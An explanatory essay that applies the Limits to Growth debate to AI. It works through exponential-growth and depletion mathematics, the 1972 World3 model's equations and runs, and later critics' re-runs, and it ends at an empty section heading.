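# Limits to Growth and AI: whether resource, energy and compute limits will end AI-driven growth

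## What exponential growth and its limits mean

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a book that Meadows, Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants. They built World3, a computer model linking population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution, and concluded that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most likely result, they found, would be a sudden fall in population and industry.

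The debate over limits to growth now extends to AI. Companies are adding AI computing capacity fast enough to double it in months, and some forecasters expect the whole economy to speed up too. Whether that growth will end involves three questions: whether a limit exists, when growth would reach it, and whether growth would then level off or collapse. A limit must exist, because nothing physical can grow forever on a finite planet, but that alone doesn't tell us whether it is ten years away or a thousand.

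### Doubling time

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. If you put $10 a year under a mattress, your savings grow linearly. If you invest $100 at 7%, an example from Meadows and colleagues, you earn $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and $8.01 in the third, because the interest also earns interest.

Anything that grows by a constant percentage takes the same time to double, however large it has become. This doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so it is 35 years at 2% and 10 years at 7%. A quantity growing continuously at a rate r (0.02 for 2%) is e^(rt) times its starting size after t years, which reaches 2 when rt is 0.693, or about 70 if the rate is written as a percentage. The rule is accurate only for small rates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing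 capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A 2.5-fold rise is growth of 150% a year, for which the rule gives a doubling time of under six months, but the actual time is about nine months.

Doubling also explains why a limit can look far away until just before it arrives. Meadows and colleagues borrow a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and will cover its pond in 30 days. The lily covers only about 3% of the pond on day 25 and half of it on day 29.

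Growth can be faster than exponential, meaning the doubling time keeps shrinking. World population grew this way for three centuries. Its growth rate rose from about 0.3% a year in 1650, a doubling time of nearly 250 years, to 2.1% in 1970, a doubling time of 33 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks AI progress could speed up in a similar way if AI systems take over the work of designing better AI systems, because each round of improvement might take less time than the one before.

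### How long a fixed stock lasts

Suppose a resource has a stock R, and people use an amount C of it this year. At constant use it lasts s = R/C years. Now let use grow at a rate r. Annual use after t years is C·e^(rt), and total use up to then is the integral of all those amounts, C(e^(rt) − 1)/r. The stock runs out when total use equals R. Dividing both sides by C gives s = (e^(rt) − 1)/r, and solving for t gives

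t = ln(rs + 1)/r

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Meadows and colleagues worked this through for chromium, a metal used in stainless steel. Known reserves were about 775 million tonnes and miners took out about 1.85 million a year, so s was about 420 years. But use was growing at 2.6% a year, so rs was 10.9 and the reserves would last ln(11.9)/0.026, or about 95 years. If new discoveries made the reserves five times as large, they would last 2,100 years at constant use and 154 years with growth. The same formula gives the following for other growth rates.

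| Growth in use per year | Doubling time (years) | Life of a 420-year stock (years) | Life of a stock five times as large (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 420 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 70 | 165 | 309 |
| 2.6% | 27 | 95 | 154 |
| 7% | 10 | 49 | 71 |
| 15% | 5 | 28 | 38 |

When use of any resource grows exponentially, a stock five times larger lasts at most a little over two doubling times longer. An error in the growth rate can therefore easily matter more than a large error in the estimated size of the stock.

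The formula's weak point is its assumption that use keeps growing by the same percentage until the last tonne is gone. It also treats reserves as fixed, though they include only the ore that people have found and can mine at a profit. Meadows and colleagues built a fuller model of a resource like chromium, in which the price rises as good ore runs short, and buyers respond by using less and switching to other metals. In that model, the resource lasted about 125 years. Use rose and then fell in a bell-shaped curve, and about 5% of the original supply stayed in the ground because it cost too much to extract. Doubling the reserves made the resource last 145 years.

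### Stocks, flows and the speed of building

Ore and oil are stocks, so every tonne people use leaves less for later. Sunlight is a flow, and using it today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply. Donella Meadows, in *Thinking in Systems*, calls non-renewable resources stock-limited and renewable ones flow-limited. A society can use the whole of a flow indefinitely, but its use cannot grow past that cap. Demand D, growing at a rate r, reaches a cap F after ln(F/D)/r years. If demand takes 1% of the flow today, it reaches the cap in about 150 years at 3% growth and about 31 years at 15%.

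Perfect recycling turns a stock into something like a flow, since the metal never leaves circulation, but it cannot sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Meadows and colleagues calculated that even if all chromium were recycled from 1970 onward, demand would exceed the total supply after 235 years.

Growth can also be limited by how fast supply can expand, even when fuel and sunlight are plentiful. If demand grows at a constant percentage, annual additions to supply must grow at the same percentage. A 100-gigawatt power grid growing at 3% a year must add 3 gigawatts in the first year. At 15%, it must add 15 gigawatts in the first year and about 60 a year a decade later, besides replacing whatever wears out. Expansion also requires manufacturing turbines and training crews, and a single power station can take several years to build.

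A limit on the speed of growth slows it without stopping it. Ord makes this point about AI capability, but the mathematics applies to growth in general. A cap on the amount gained each year pushes exponential growth towards linear growth. A cap on the percentage gained each year turns faster-than-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. He thinks a minimum time for each research cycle is especially likely to impose such a cap, since some steps, such as designing a successor to today's chip-making machines, take decades.

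### What is supposed to be growing

People who say that AI will or won't hit a limit may mean a limit on the capability of AI systems, on the compute and energy used to train and run them, or on economic output. The kind of evidence differs for each.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run on its list, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Energy use doesn't rise in proportion to compute, because newer chips do more calculation per unit of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts,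 comparable to New York state.

Capability has no natural unit, so a claim that AI capability is growing exponentially means little without a stated scale. Chess programs have gained a roughly steady number of points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, which is linear growth. But Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds of one player beating another. On that measure, the programs have improved exponentially. The choice of scale can also determine whether growth has a ceiling. As a system's error rate falls to zero, its accuracy approaches a maximum of 100%, while its average time between mistakes grows without limit.

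Economic output has an agreed unit, gross domestic product (GDP), but forecasts of how AI will affect it vary widely. Explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), based on a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has output growing at its historical trend of 2.07% a year until the end of 2026, 15% in 2027 and 30% a year from 2028. The doubling time would fall from 34 years to under three. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of AI could eventually add 7% to annual world output over ten years, whereas growth of 30% a year would multiply output almost fourteenfold in the same time.

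Whether output on that scale needs proportionally more energy depends on decoupling, which means that economic output grows faster than the energy or materials it uses, or grows while that use falls. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) gauges this by dividing GDP by energy use, in dollars per kilowatt-hour. When growth rates are small, energy use grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate at which this ratio improves. If output grows at 3% a year and the ratio improves at 2%, energy use grows at 1% and still doubles every 70 years, so this decoupling only postpones a limit on energy. To hold energy use flat under explosive growth, the ratio would have to improve by 30% every year. AI could raise or lower the ratio, since it uses a lot of energy but could also cut waste in factories, logistics and power grids.

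A limit on one of these quantities need not limit the others. If the supply of chips stopped growing, better algorithms could still raise capability using existing compute. Capability could rise quickly while output barely grew, if production depended on a task that AI could not speed up (a bottleneck). Physical industry and measured output can also grow at different rates. Much of what an economy sells is services, and new kinds of product are hard to count in GDP, so GDP might not reflect how fast factories were multiplying.

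### How growth ends

If the pressure against growth builds up early enough, growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. This is usually described by the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the growing quantity, k is its initial growth rate and K is the limit. While A is small, the second term is negligible and the curve looks exponential, so early data cannot show where growth will level off. The percentage growth rate falls by half when A reaches half of K, and to zero when A reaches K.

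The logistic equation assumes that growth responds immediately to its limit, which is often false. Suppose growth continues for five years past a sustainable level because nobody has noticed or because the factories are already under construction. At 3% a year, the quantity ends up 16% above that level, and at 15% a year it reaches twice that level. The same delay does much more harm when growth is fast, which is why Meadows and colleagues compare growing under such delays to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where the only safe course is to slow down.

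What happens after a quantity grows past its limit depends on the damage it does. It may sink back to the limit, perhaps swinging above and below it for a while. Or it may damage the resource it depends on, which lowers the limit itself, as when deer without predators strip their range until the soil erodes. Overshoot and collapse is growth that passes a sustainable level because feedback arrives late, and then falls back sharply. It was the usual ending in the World3 runs that left growth unchecked. It can happen only when there is a stock to deplete, such as soil, ore or the capacity of air and water to absorb waste. A society can't overshoot sunlight in this sense, because it can't use more than arrives, but it could still build more solar-powered industry than its panels can run.

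Growth may also continue by switching to another input. *The Limits to Growth* gives the example of American cities, which ran out of land at the centre and built upward with skyscrapers and lifts. Then the streets could not carry enough goods and workers, so the cities built expressways and mass transit. Each solution let growth continue until it met a different constraint, and by 1970 most of the larger cities had stopped growing. The book presents this as a warning, but an optimist could point out that the switching worked for a very long time.

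### Two claims about AI

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI brings the limits closer. Any steady growth in energy demand eventually exhausts what the Earth can supply, and they think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. The time to reach a limit is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate, so demand growing five times as fast would reach it in about a fifth of the time.

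The argument that AI removes limits to growth starts with labour. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so a shortage of workers eventually held back output however many machines an economy had. AI and robots that could do all the work, including building more robots, would end that shortage and let industry keep doubling, which is called an industrial explosion.

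These claims concern different limits, and both could be true. If AI removes the limit set by human labour, industry will grow faster and reach a limit on energy sooner.

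## The 1972 World3 simulation and how it produces collapse

Meadows and colleagues' main conclusion from World3 was that growth freed from one limit soon runs into another. They published twelve runs of the model, and growth ended before 2100 in every run that left population or industry free to expand. How far that result applies to the real world depends mostly on a handful of the model's equations.

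### Where the model came from

World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had spent his early career on automatic control systems. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) describes how Forrester moved to MIT's management school in 1956 and began applying the engineering idea of feedback to companies. Firms hired and laid off workers in waves, for example, because managers reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. Forrester named the method system dynamics and later used it to model whole cities.

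In the summer of 1970 Forrester presented his ideas to the Club of Rome, which the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei had brought together two years earlier. The Club wanted to study poverty, pollution, unemployment and other problems as one connected system, because it thought people failed to solve them by taking them one at a time. Forrester sketched a model of the world on the flight home and had a working version, World2, within weeks. He preferred to continue independently, so his former student Dennis Meadows assembled a team to build the Club's version, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation.

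Forrester also shaped the question. In the Great Transition Initiative interview *growing growing gone*, Dennis Meadows credits him with the insight that hunger, poverty and oil depletion are symptoms of an underlying problem, material growth in a finite world. So the team suspected growth before it had a model. This is a reason to check which of the model's results come from data and which from assumptions, though it doesn't make the model wrong.

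### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

World3 simulates the years 1900 to 2100. Each of its sectors contains stocks, which are accumulated quantities such as people, factories or ore. In every time step the computer adds the flows into a stock and subtracts the flows out of it. Industrial capital, for example, rises with investment and falls as machines wear out (depreciation). The resource stock has an outflow but no inflow, so it can only fall.

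Hayes, who translated the program line by line into another computer language, counts about 150 equations, of which 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. Most of the others describe how one thing influences another, such as how food per person affects life expectancy. Many are short tables of numbers, and the computer interpolates between the entries. The model has more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, which the team took from data or, where it had none, from judgement.

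A feedback loop exists when a change in one quantity affects others and eventually comes back to affect the first. A reinforcing loop amplifies the original change. For example, factories make machines, which are used to build more factories. A balancing loop counteracts the change. When population outgrows the food supply, food per person falls, more people die, and population drops back. In World3, population and industrial capital each have a reinforcing loop, and growth is exponential as long as those two loops outweigh the balancing ones.

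### How depletion shrinks industry

In the run that the team took as its baseline, the cost of getting resources out of the ground ends growth long before the ground is empty. WorldDynamics, a software library that reproduces World3, lists the equations from the team's 1974 technical report. Industrial output is

Q = K(1 − f)u/v

where K is industrial capital, f is the share of it that works at obtaining resources, u is the share of capital in use, and v is the amount of capital it takes to produce one unit of output a year. In the version of World3 by the software company Wolfram, v is 3 years by default, which means that $3 of machinery makes $1 of goods a year.

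The share f depends only on how much of the original resource stock remains. It stays at 5% until 40% of the stock is gone, and then climbs steeply.

Some of the output goes back into industry as investment. People consume 43% of it, the default in Wolfram's *S_FIOA_Cons_Const*, a component of the same software. Agriculture and services take 10% each when food and services per person match what people at that income expect. Industry gets whatever remains, which is 37%. Suppose that machinery lasts 14 years on average, so that a fourteenth of it wears out each year. With all capital in use, it then grows at the rate

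g = 0.37(1 − f)/3 − 1/14

which gives the following.

| Resource stock remaining | Share of capital used to obtain resources (f) | Growth of industrial capital per year (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 60–100% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.0% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.4% |
| 10% | 90% | −5.9% |

Investment falls below depreciation once mining takes more than 42% of capital, which happens with about a third of the resource still in the ground. Output starts to fall before then, because capital that moves into mining no longer makes goods. As the remaining resource drops from 40% to 30% of the original stock, the share of capital left for making goods drops from 80% to 50%, so output falls by more than a third even if total capital stays the same.

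Industry also passes through that stretch quickly. The team assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use, and that they were 95% of the 1900 stock. A tenth of the 1900 stock would therefore last about 26 years at the 1970 rate, or under seven years if use has grown fourfold by then.

Resource use grows with both population and wealth. The team expected other countries to follow the American pattern, in which consumption of steel and copper per person rose steeply with income and then levelled off. In the model, resource use per person levels off at seven times the 1970 world average.

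Once industry shrinks, farms run short of fertiliser and fuel, and hospitals run short of equipment. Food shortages hurt industry in turn, because agriculture takes a larger share of output as food per person falls. When food per person is half what people expect, agriculture takes 20% of output instead of 10%, which leaves 27% for industry. Capital then starts to shrink when about 40% of the resource stock remains, instead of a third.

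Oddly, the equation applies f to all industrial capital, however little of the resource industry is using. An economy that had cut its ore use by 90% would still have to devote half its capital to obtaining resources once 70% of the stock was gone. Mining also doesn't become more efficient in the baseline run, so the same degree of depletion always requires the same share of capital.

Labour hardly affects output, because the number of workers matters only through u, which drops when jobs outnumber workers. Otherwise, doubling the capital doubles the output. Industry in World3 therefore works much like the automated economy that some people expect from AI. If people reinvested all of the output instead of 37%, industrial capital would grow by about 25% a year while resources were plentiful. Labour doesn't cause the collapse in the baseline run, so lifting the labour limit would not prevent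 it.

### The runs of 1972

The team's baseline, the standard run, assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy has worked since 1900. Each later run changes something that might prevent the collapse. The technology changes all start in 1975, except the larger resource stock, which is there from the beginning.

| Run | What the team changed | What ended growth |
|---|---|---|
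| Standard run | Nothing | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resource stock | Pollution |
| "Unlimited" resources | Twice the stock, and recycling that cuts the use of new resources per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution control | "Unlimited" resources, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Higher yields | "Unlimited" resources, pollution control and doubled farm yields | Pollution |
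| Birth control | "Unlimited" resources, pollution control and perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later than with pollution control alone |
| All technologies | All of the above | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |
| Constant population | Births equal to deaths from 1975, with no new technology | Resource depletion |
| Constant population and capital | Births equal to deaths from 1975, and investment equal to depreciation from 1985 | Deliberate limits; resource shortages later reduced output |
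| Stabilised world | Constant population and capital, with technology and changes in spending | Deliberate limits; no collapse by 2100 |

Doubling the resource stock achieves little, because by the depletion formula it delays depletion by at most about the time it takes resource use to double. Industry keeps growing during that time and pollutes more. Pollutants in World3 break down naturally, but this balancing loop weakens as they build up. At 100 times the 1970 level, their half-life is about five times as long as in 1970.

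In World3, pollution damages soil before it does much harm to people. At ten times the 1970 level of pollution, farmland loses 10% of its fertility a year, while life expectancy falls by only 1%. The team had very little data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so it tried several curves. The model behaved in broadly the same way with each, and the team chose one it considered conservative.

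In the run with "unlimited" resources, the team assumed, as optimists did, that nuclear energy would make it possible to mine poor ores and the sea bed. Resource shortages disappeared. Industry rose a little higher than in the run with doubled resources, and population then fell faster and further.

Controlling pollution let population and industry grow until farmland ran short. New farmland becomes more expensive to develop because, as Meadows, Randers and Meadows explain in a synopsis of the 2004 edition, the remaining land is drier or steeper or has thinner soil. In the equations, a new hectare costs $1,500 to develop when half of the world's potential farmland is still unused and $7,400 when a tenth is. Raising yields on existing land also gets harder. The first $40 a year of inputs per hectare triples the yield, but spending $1,000 raises it only tenfold. So food production absorbed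 a growing share of industry's output, and investment fell, much as it did when mining absorbed capital in the standard run.

With doubled yields, industrial output per person briefly came close to the American level of 1970. But industry was soon producing four times as much, which cancelled the fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output. Perfect birth control slowed population growth without stopping it, since it prevents only unwanted births and many parents in the model want large families. Combining all the technologies extended growth, but intensive farming wore out the soil. Land farmed at five times its natural yield lasts only about a twentieth as long.

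The limits kept returning because the team gave each technology a one-time effect while growth kept compounding. If a technology cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter, industry can double twice before pollution returns to its original level. Cutting it to a sixteenth would allow four doublings. No single improvement, however large, can keep up with continued doubling, but improvements that also compound could. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether technology improves once or continually.

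The team also tried to stop the growth itself. Holding population constant was not enough, because output per person then grew very fast and industry used up the resources. Holding industrial capital constant as well avoided the collapse, though resource shortages eventually reduced output. To get a stable world, the team added resource saving, pollution control, soil conservation and longer-lasting machinery, and moved spending from manufactured goods towards services and food. Population then settled slightly above its 1970 level, though the simulated world was still slowly using up its resources. Average income was about $1,800 a year, half the American average and three times the world average at the time.

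In a less drastic version, couples had perfect birth control and wanted two children on average, and society kept industrial output per person near its 1975 level. The result was a larger population with a lower standard of living, though still above the world average of the time. When the team postponed these policies to 2000, the world used about as many resources in the 25-year delay as the earlier version used in 125 years.

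### Why growth overshoots

Several delays carry growth in World3 past its limits. The pollution delay is 20 years in Wolfram's settings for the 2004 edition. Pollution passes through three stages in a row, each holding it for a third of the delay on average. If industry releases 4% more pollution each year, the amount reaching soil and people at any time is about half the amount being released. Even if everyone reacted instantly to the damage, twice as much pollution would already be on its way.

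Population has a longer delay, because children already born will grow up and have children of their own. Meadows and colleagues calculated that if Mexico's birth rate fell to replacement level by 2000, its population would still grow until 2060, from 50 million to 130 million. People also take a generation or two to want smaller families after incomes rise. In the standard run, population therefore keeps growing for a while after industry has started to shrink, and falls only when lack of food and health care raises the death rate.

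The resource sector has no explicit delay of this kind, but the table for f has a similar effect. Industry uses 5% of its capital to obtain resources whether it has consumed a twentieth of the stock or two-fifths. Depletion therefore doesn't raise this share until the economy is very large, and by then people have built factories that need resources on the same scale.

The 1992 edition, *Beyond the Limits*, describes overshoot as something a society can still correct by easing back down, without necessarily reducing its population or standard of living. Overshoot becomes collapse if the problems outgrow people's capacity to deal with them.

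### How the later editions represented technology

The 1992 and 2004 editions made only subtle changes to the model, according to Hayes, and repeated the original conclusions. But they treated technology differently. In 1972 it arrived in a single step, took effect at once and mostly cost nothing. In the later editions it improves gradually, takes time to reach factories and farms, and uses up capital.

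In Insight Maker's *Clone of The World3-03 Model with Scenario Description*, an online copy of the 2004 model, the second scenario doubles the resource stock. The next scenarios add, in turn, technology that cuts pollution, technology that raises farm yields, protection of farmland from 2002, and technology that saves resources. Each of the three technologies can improve by up to 4% a year. In Wolfram's settings for the run that combines them all, technology takes 20 years to develop.

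If pollution per unit of output falls 4% a year, it takes about 34 years to reach a quarter of its starting level, or more than half a century with the 20-year delay. The team had assumed the same cut would happen in a single step in 1975. But the 4% decline continues past that point, so if industry also grows 4% a year, total pollution stays roughly level, which no fixed reduction could achieve.

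*The Limits to Growth* included the cost of technology by having it raise v, the capital needed per unit of output. If cleaner processes raise v from 3 years to 3.6, the same factories produce a sixth less. By the formula above, industrial capital then grows at 2.6% a year instead of 4.6%, even if resources cost no more to obtain.

In 1972 the team found no set of technologies that avoided collapse. In the 2004 edition, with all of its technologies in place, the simulated world supported a large and fairly prosperous population. Decline came later and more gently, as the accumulated cost of the technologies lowered living standards. So in World3, whether growth ends in a crash or a slow decline depends on the assumptions about technology.

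### What the authors claimed

Meadows and colleagues used their runs to look for what they called behaviour modes, the general ways a quantity changes over time, such as steady growth, levelling off, oscillation or collapse. They said repeatedly that the runs were not predictions. They compared the problem to throwing a ball into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting exactly where and when it will land takes precise measurements. They left the vertical scales off their graphs for this reason, and wrote that they could not forecast the population of the United States or the output of Brazil.

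*The Limits to Growth* also claims that its graphs are valid only up to the point where collapse begins, although the declines they show after that point made the book famous. The model contains no politics, wars or epidemics, and the people in it keep the same attitudes to family size and spending while society falls apart. The book argues that real people would change their behaviour, but cannot say how.

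*The Limits to Growth* commits to only one date, saying that growth will reach its limits within a hundred years if nothing major changes. It treats this as safe because its model uses optimistic values wherever there was doubt. Growth could continue until the 2070s without contradicting the claim.

The World3 modelers were confident in their conclusions because they thought the structure of the feedback loops mattered more than the numbers. They argued that large changes in the data could alter the timing of a collapse or the rate of growth, but would not generally prevent a collapse. They supported this by varying individual assumptions, but Hayes notes that they did no statistical analysis of the errors. A collapse that came decades late would be consistent with their idea, while a plausible set of numbers that let growth continue or level off gently would count against it.

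## Critics who re-ran the model with different assumptions

In 1972 Meadows and colleagues tested technologies that improved only once, and their World3 model still collapsed. When several critics instead assumed that technology would keep improving every year, the model no longer collapsed. This shifted the debate to how fast technology can improve, for how long, and at what cost.

### The first re-runs

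Robert Boyd published one of the earliest tests, a short note in *Science* in 1972. He added technology as a variable to World2, Forrester's smaller forerunner of World3. Technology grew over time and eased the economy's pressure on everything else, and the model then produced lasting prosperity. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, cites the note as a guide to the two extreme positions in the debate. The note was mainly valuable for showing that World2 could not show which position was right, because it would produce either future depending on the assumptions used.

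In a *Nature* paper the same year, Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries changed the model so that people respond to worsening conditions. Newspapers reported the result as a flaw in the MIT work.

*Models of Doom* (1973), by Cole and other researchers at the University of Sussex, was a more thorough critique that examined the model sector by sector. The Sussex team had a draft of World3's technical documentation, which was not published until more than two and a half years after *The Limits to Growth*. William Page, who covered resources, described how the model would behave with more optimistic assumptions about technology and supply. Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair objected that using a single variable for all pollutants draws attention away from local problems that people can still solve. Marie Jahoda argued that the sharp turns in human history had come from people changing their social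 arrangements, which World3 could not represent.

Hecox thought the critics' argument also had a gap. They expected society to adapt but did not explain why it would notice the damage in time, when some of it appears only after it is too late to prevent.

### Nordhaus and Forrester on population

The economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's World2 model in a 1973 article called "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He told the Dutch journalist Oltmans about his objections in *On Growth* (1974). Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, whereas almost every study had found that it grows more slowly. Nordhaus ran a simplified version of World2 with a constant or slightly falling population, and people in the model became richer than they had ever been.

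Nordhaus also objected that World2 had no technical progress and no prices. Output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century, yet in the model the same inputs always gave the same output. When a resource ran short, its price did not rise and firms did not economise or recycle. But he told Oltmans that nobody could say what rate of technical progress would be enough to keep growth going.

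Forrester and two colleagues replied to Nordhaus in 1974. Ugo Bardi, a physical chemist who takes Forrester's side, recounts the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus had compared birth rates in real countries with a single World2 equation that links births to the material standard of living. That equation holds food, crowding and pollution fixed, but in real countries they change as income rises. When Forrester ran the whole model, its birth rates followed the same general pattern as the data.

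Forrester was right about that comparison, because a single equation with everything else held constant is not a forecast. But his point about birth rates does not answer the objections about technology and prices, which matter more. The Meadows team had held population constant in World3, and industry still used up its resources.

### The rate of progress that offsets depletion

Nordhaus eventually put a number on the missing rate. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, set out a small growth model in which output depends on labour, natural resources, land, capital and technology. It uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, which means that a 1% increase in any input always raises output by the same percentage. He put these percentages at 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital, and 0.1 each for resources and land. Land is fixed, capital grows in line with output, population grows at a rate n, and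 resource use falls at a rate μ as the stock runs down. Output per person then grows at the rate

g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ)/0.8

where h is technical progress, the yearly increase in output from the same inputs. The term 0.2n is the drag from more people sharing the same land and resources, and 0.1μ is the drag from depletion. If population grows 1% a year and resource use falls 0.5% a year, the two drags add up to 0.25%.

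| Technical progress per year (h) | Growth of output per person per year | Output per person after a century (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.3% | 0.73 |
| 0.25% | 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 8.9 |

In the model, living standards shrink forever if technical progress is just below 0.25% a year and grow forever if it is just above. Technical progress in developed countries had historically been 1–2% a year, four to eight times that rate. Nordhaus added that the tests in *The Limits to Growth*, such as doubling the resource stock, could never have revealed this threshold because they did not change any growth rates.

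The model is too simple to show how growth would end, though. It has no delays, so it cannot overshoot. Even with no technical progress, output per person falls by only about a quarter in a century, far less than in World3's collapse. Nordhaus largely ignored overshoot, remarking that a system with so many equations and lags could be expected to oscillate.

The result also depends on how easily other inputs can replace resources. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so capital and labour can always make up for scarce ore. Nordhaus calls a scarce input essential when the elasticity is below 1. Its share of costs then rises towards 100%, and without technical progress output eventually shrinks as fast as the supply of that input. He lists an essential natural resource as one of four "lethal conditions", along with land that is essential for food, a population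 that grows with income until wages fall to subsistence, and pollution that accumulates. He accepts that even a perfect price system could not prevent decline if one of these held, and that whether any of them holds is an empirical question.

General technical progress is no help against accumulating pollution, because it raises output, and emissions rise with it. Suppose each unit of output Y releases v units of a pollutant, nature removes a share α of the accumulated stock each year, and the stock must stay below a dangerous level P*. The largest output that people can sustain is

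Y* = αP*/v

which contains no term for general progress. Only cutting v raises the ceiling, and if v falls 2% a year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year.

Nordhaus illustrated this with carbon dioxide. He supposed that doubling its concentration, by adding about 600 billion tonnes of carbon to the air, would be catastrophic. If carbon stays in the air for about 120 years, natural processes remove 5 billion tonnes a year at that level. About two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tonnes a year without passing that level, only a quarter more than it emitted in 1992. If emissions per unit of output had not fallen, world output could have grown only slightly above its 1992 level. He said nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

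Nordhaus claimed that both the 1972 and the 1992 editions ruled out continuing technical progress. This was true of their baseline runs, but in some runs in *Beyond the Limits* technology kept improving.

### How fast technology would have to improve in World3

The same kind of threshold applies to World3's resource sector. Let industry grow at a rate g while resource use per unit of output falls at a rate p. If p is larger than g, resource use shrinks every year, and the total that industry will ever use is C/(p − g), where C is this year's use. A stock that would last s years at this year's use is enough forever if

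p − g ≥ 1/s

With World3's 250-year stock, resource saving would have to outpace industrial growth by 0.4 percentage points. To stop depletion before mining costs begin to rise, it would have to outpace growth by about 1.1 points.

These are conditions for growth that lasts forever, and getting safely to 2100 is less demanding. Simons (2001), in *Technology Benchmarks for Sustained Economic Growth*, used World3 to estimate how fast several key technologies would have to improve, and compared those rates with actual ones. He fed in a path for population and industry, then searched for the slowest steady improvement from 2000 onward that met his tests for a safe outcome. One test for resources was that extraction should take no more than 10% of industrial effort. The results below use the United Nations' medium population forecast of the time.

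| Growth of industry per year | Required yearly fall in resource use per unit of output, smaller resource stock | Same, larger resource stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 4.1% | 1.9% |

The two columns use the two estimates of total resources that the World3 team itself considered. Simons estimated that resource use per unit of industrial output had been falling by about 2% a year since 1970. That would have allowed industry to grow 4% a year under the larger estimate, but not even 2% under the smaller one.

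The results for food and pollution were similar. With 2% industrial growth, recent rates of improvement were enough, provided that farmers protected their soil better against erosion and kept it fertile. If they did not, crop technology had to improve by 3.5% a year, five times its recent rate. In the scenario with high population growth and 4% industrial growth, even cutting pollution per unit of output by 4% a year, raising yields by 2% a year and protecting the soil was not quite enough on most of his tests.

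The critics were right that World3 need not collapse this century if technology improves at fairly ordinary rates. But no single rate is safe, because the required rate rises with the growth of industry. His runs also optimistically assume that technology costs nothing and that the growth path is fixed in advance, so trouble in one sector cannot slow the others.

Simons also proved, with a simpler model of his own, that a society can decline even if its environmental technology is at every moment better than on a path that just avoids collapse. Better technology keeps the environment healthier, so the economy grows faster and sooner reaches the size at which damage rises steeply. If technology then loses its lead, it may not be good enough for the larger economy. A temporary lead can therefore make things worse unless society uses the time to prepare.

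### Thin data

Nordhaus wrote in 1973 that none of World2's 22 non-linear relationships came from data or empirical studies. Bardi, in Resilience, answers that Forrester and the Meadows team used historical data to set their constants but left it off their graphs for clarity. He adds that the Sussex team examined the data closely and found some of it insufficient, but never claimed there was none. By 1992 Nordhaus had softened his complaint, crediting the Meadows team with fitting some equations to data and documenting the model unusually well, but noting that they had not estimated its behavioural equations statistically.

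The pollution equations drew the most criticism. According to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), critics said the team had based them largely on opinion because few proven facts existed. Dennis Meadows replied that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970.

That reply is weak. Under the model's assumptions, the world of 1970 was far short of the point where extraction costs begin to rise, so nothing that had happened by then could test the part of the table that causes the collapse. The damage from very high pollution also appears only at levels many times higher than the world had experienced. A good fit to seventy years of growth is therefore evidence for the equations that produce growth, but it provides almost no evidence about the ones that end it.

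The model's complexity is a further reason for caution. Nordhaus built a toy economy from three equations, in which output depends on labour and the birth rate rises with income. Depending on the values of two coefficients, output per person grew steadily, swung in a regular cycle, or fluctuated without settling into a pattern. He doubted that anyone, including World3's critics, fully understood the behaviour of so large a model. Allen similarly examined two modified versions of the world model in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975), written for the research organisation RAND, and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated its fitness as a guide to policy.

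None of this shows that growth can continue. Nordhaus's 1–2% a year was measured from past data, and assuming it will last another century is as much an extrapolation as anything in World3. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, thought that ultimate limits indisputably exist, but that nobody had proved, or could prove, that strict physical limits were imminent.

### What faster research would and would not change

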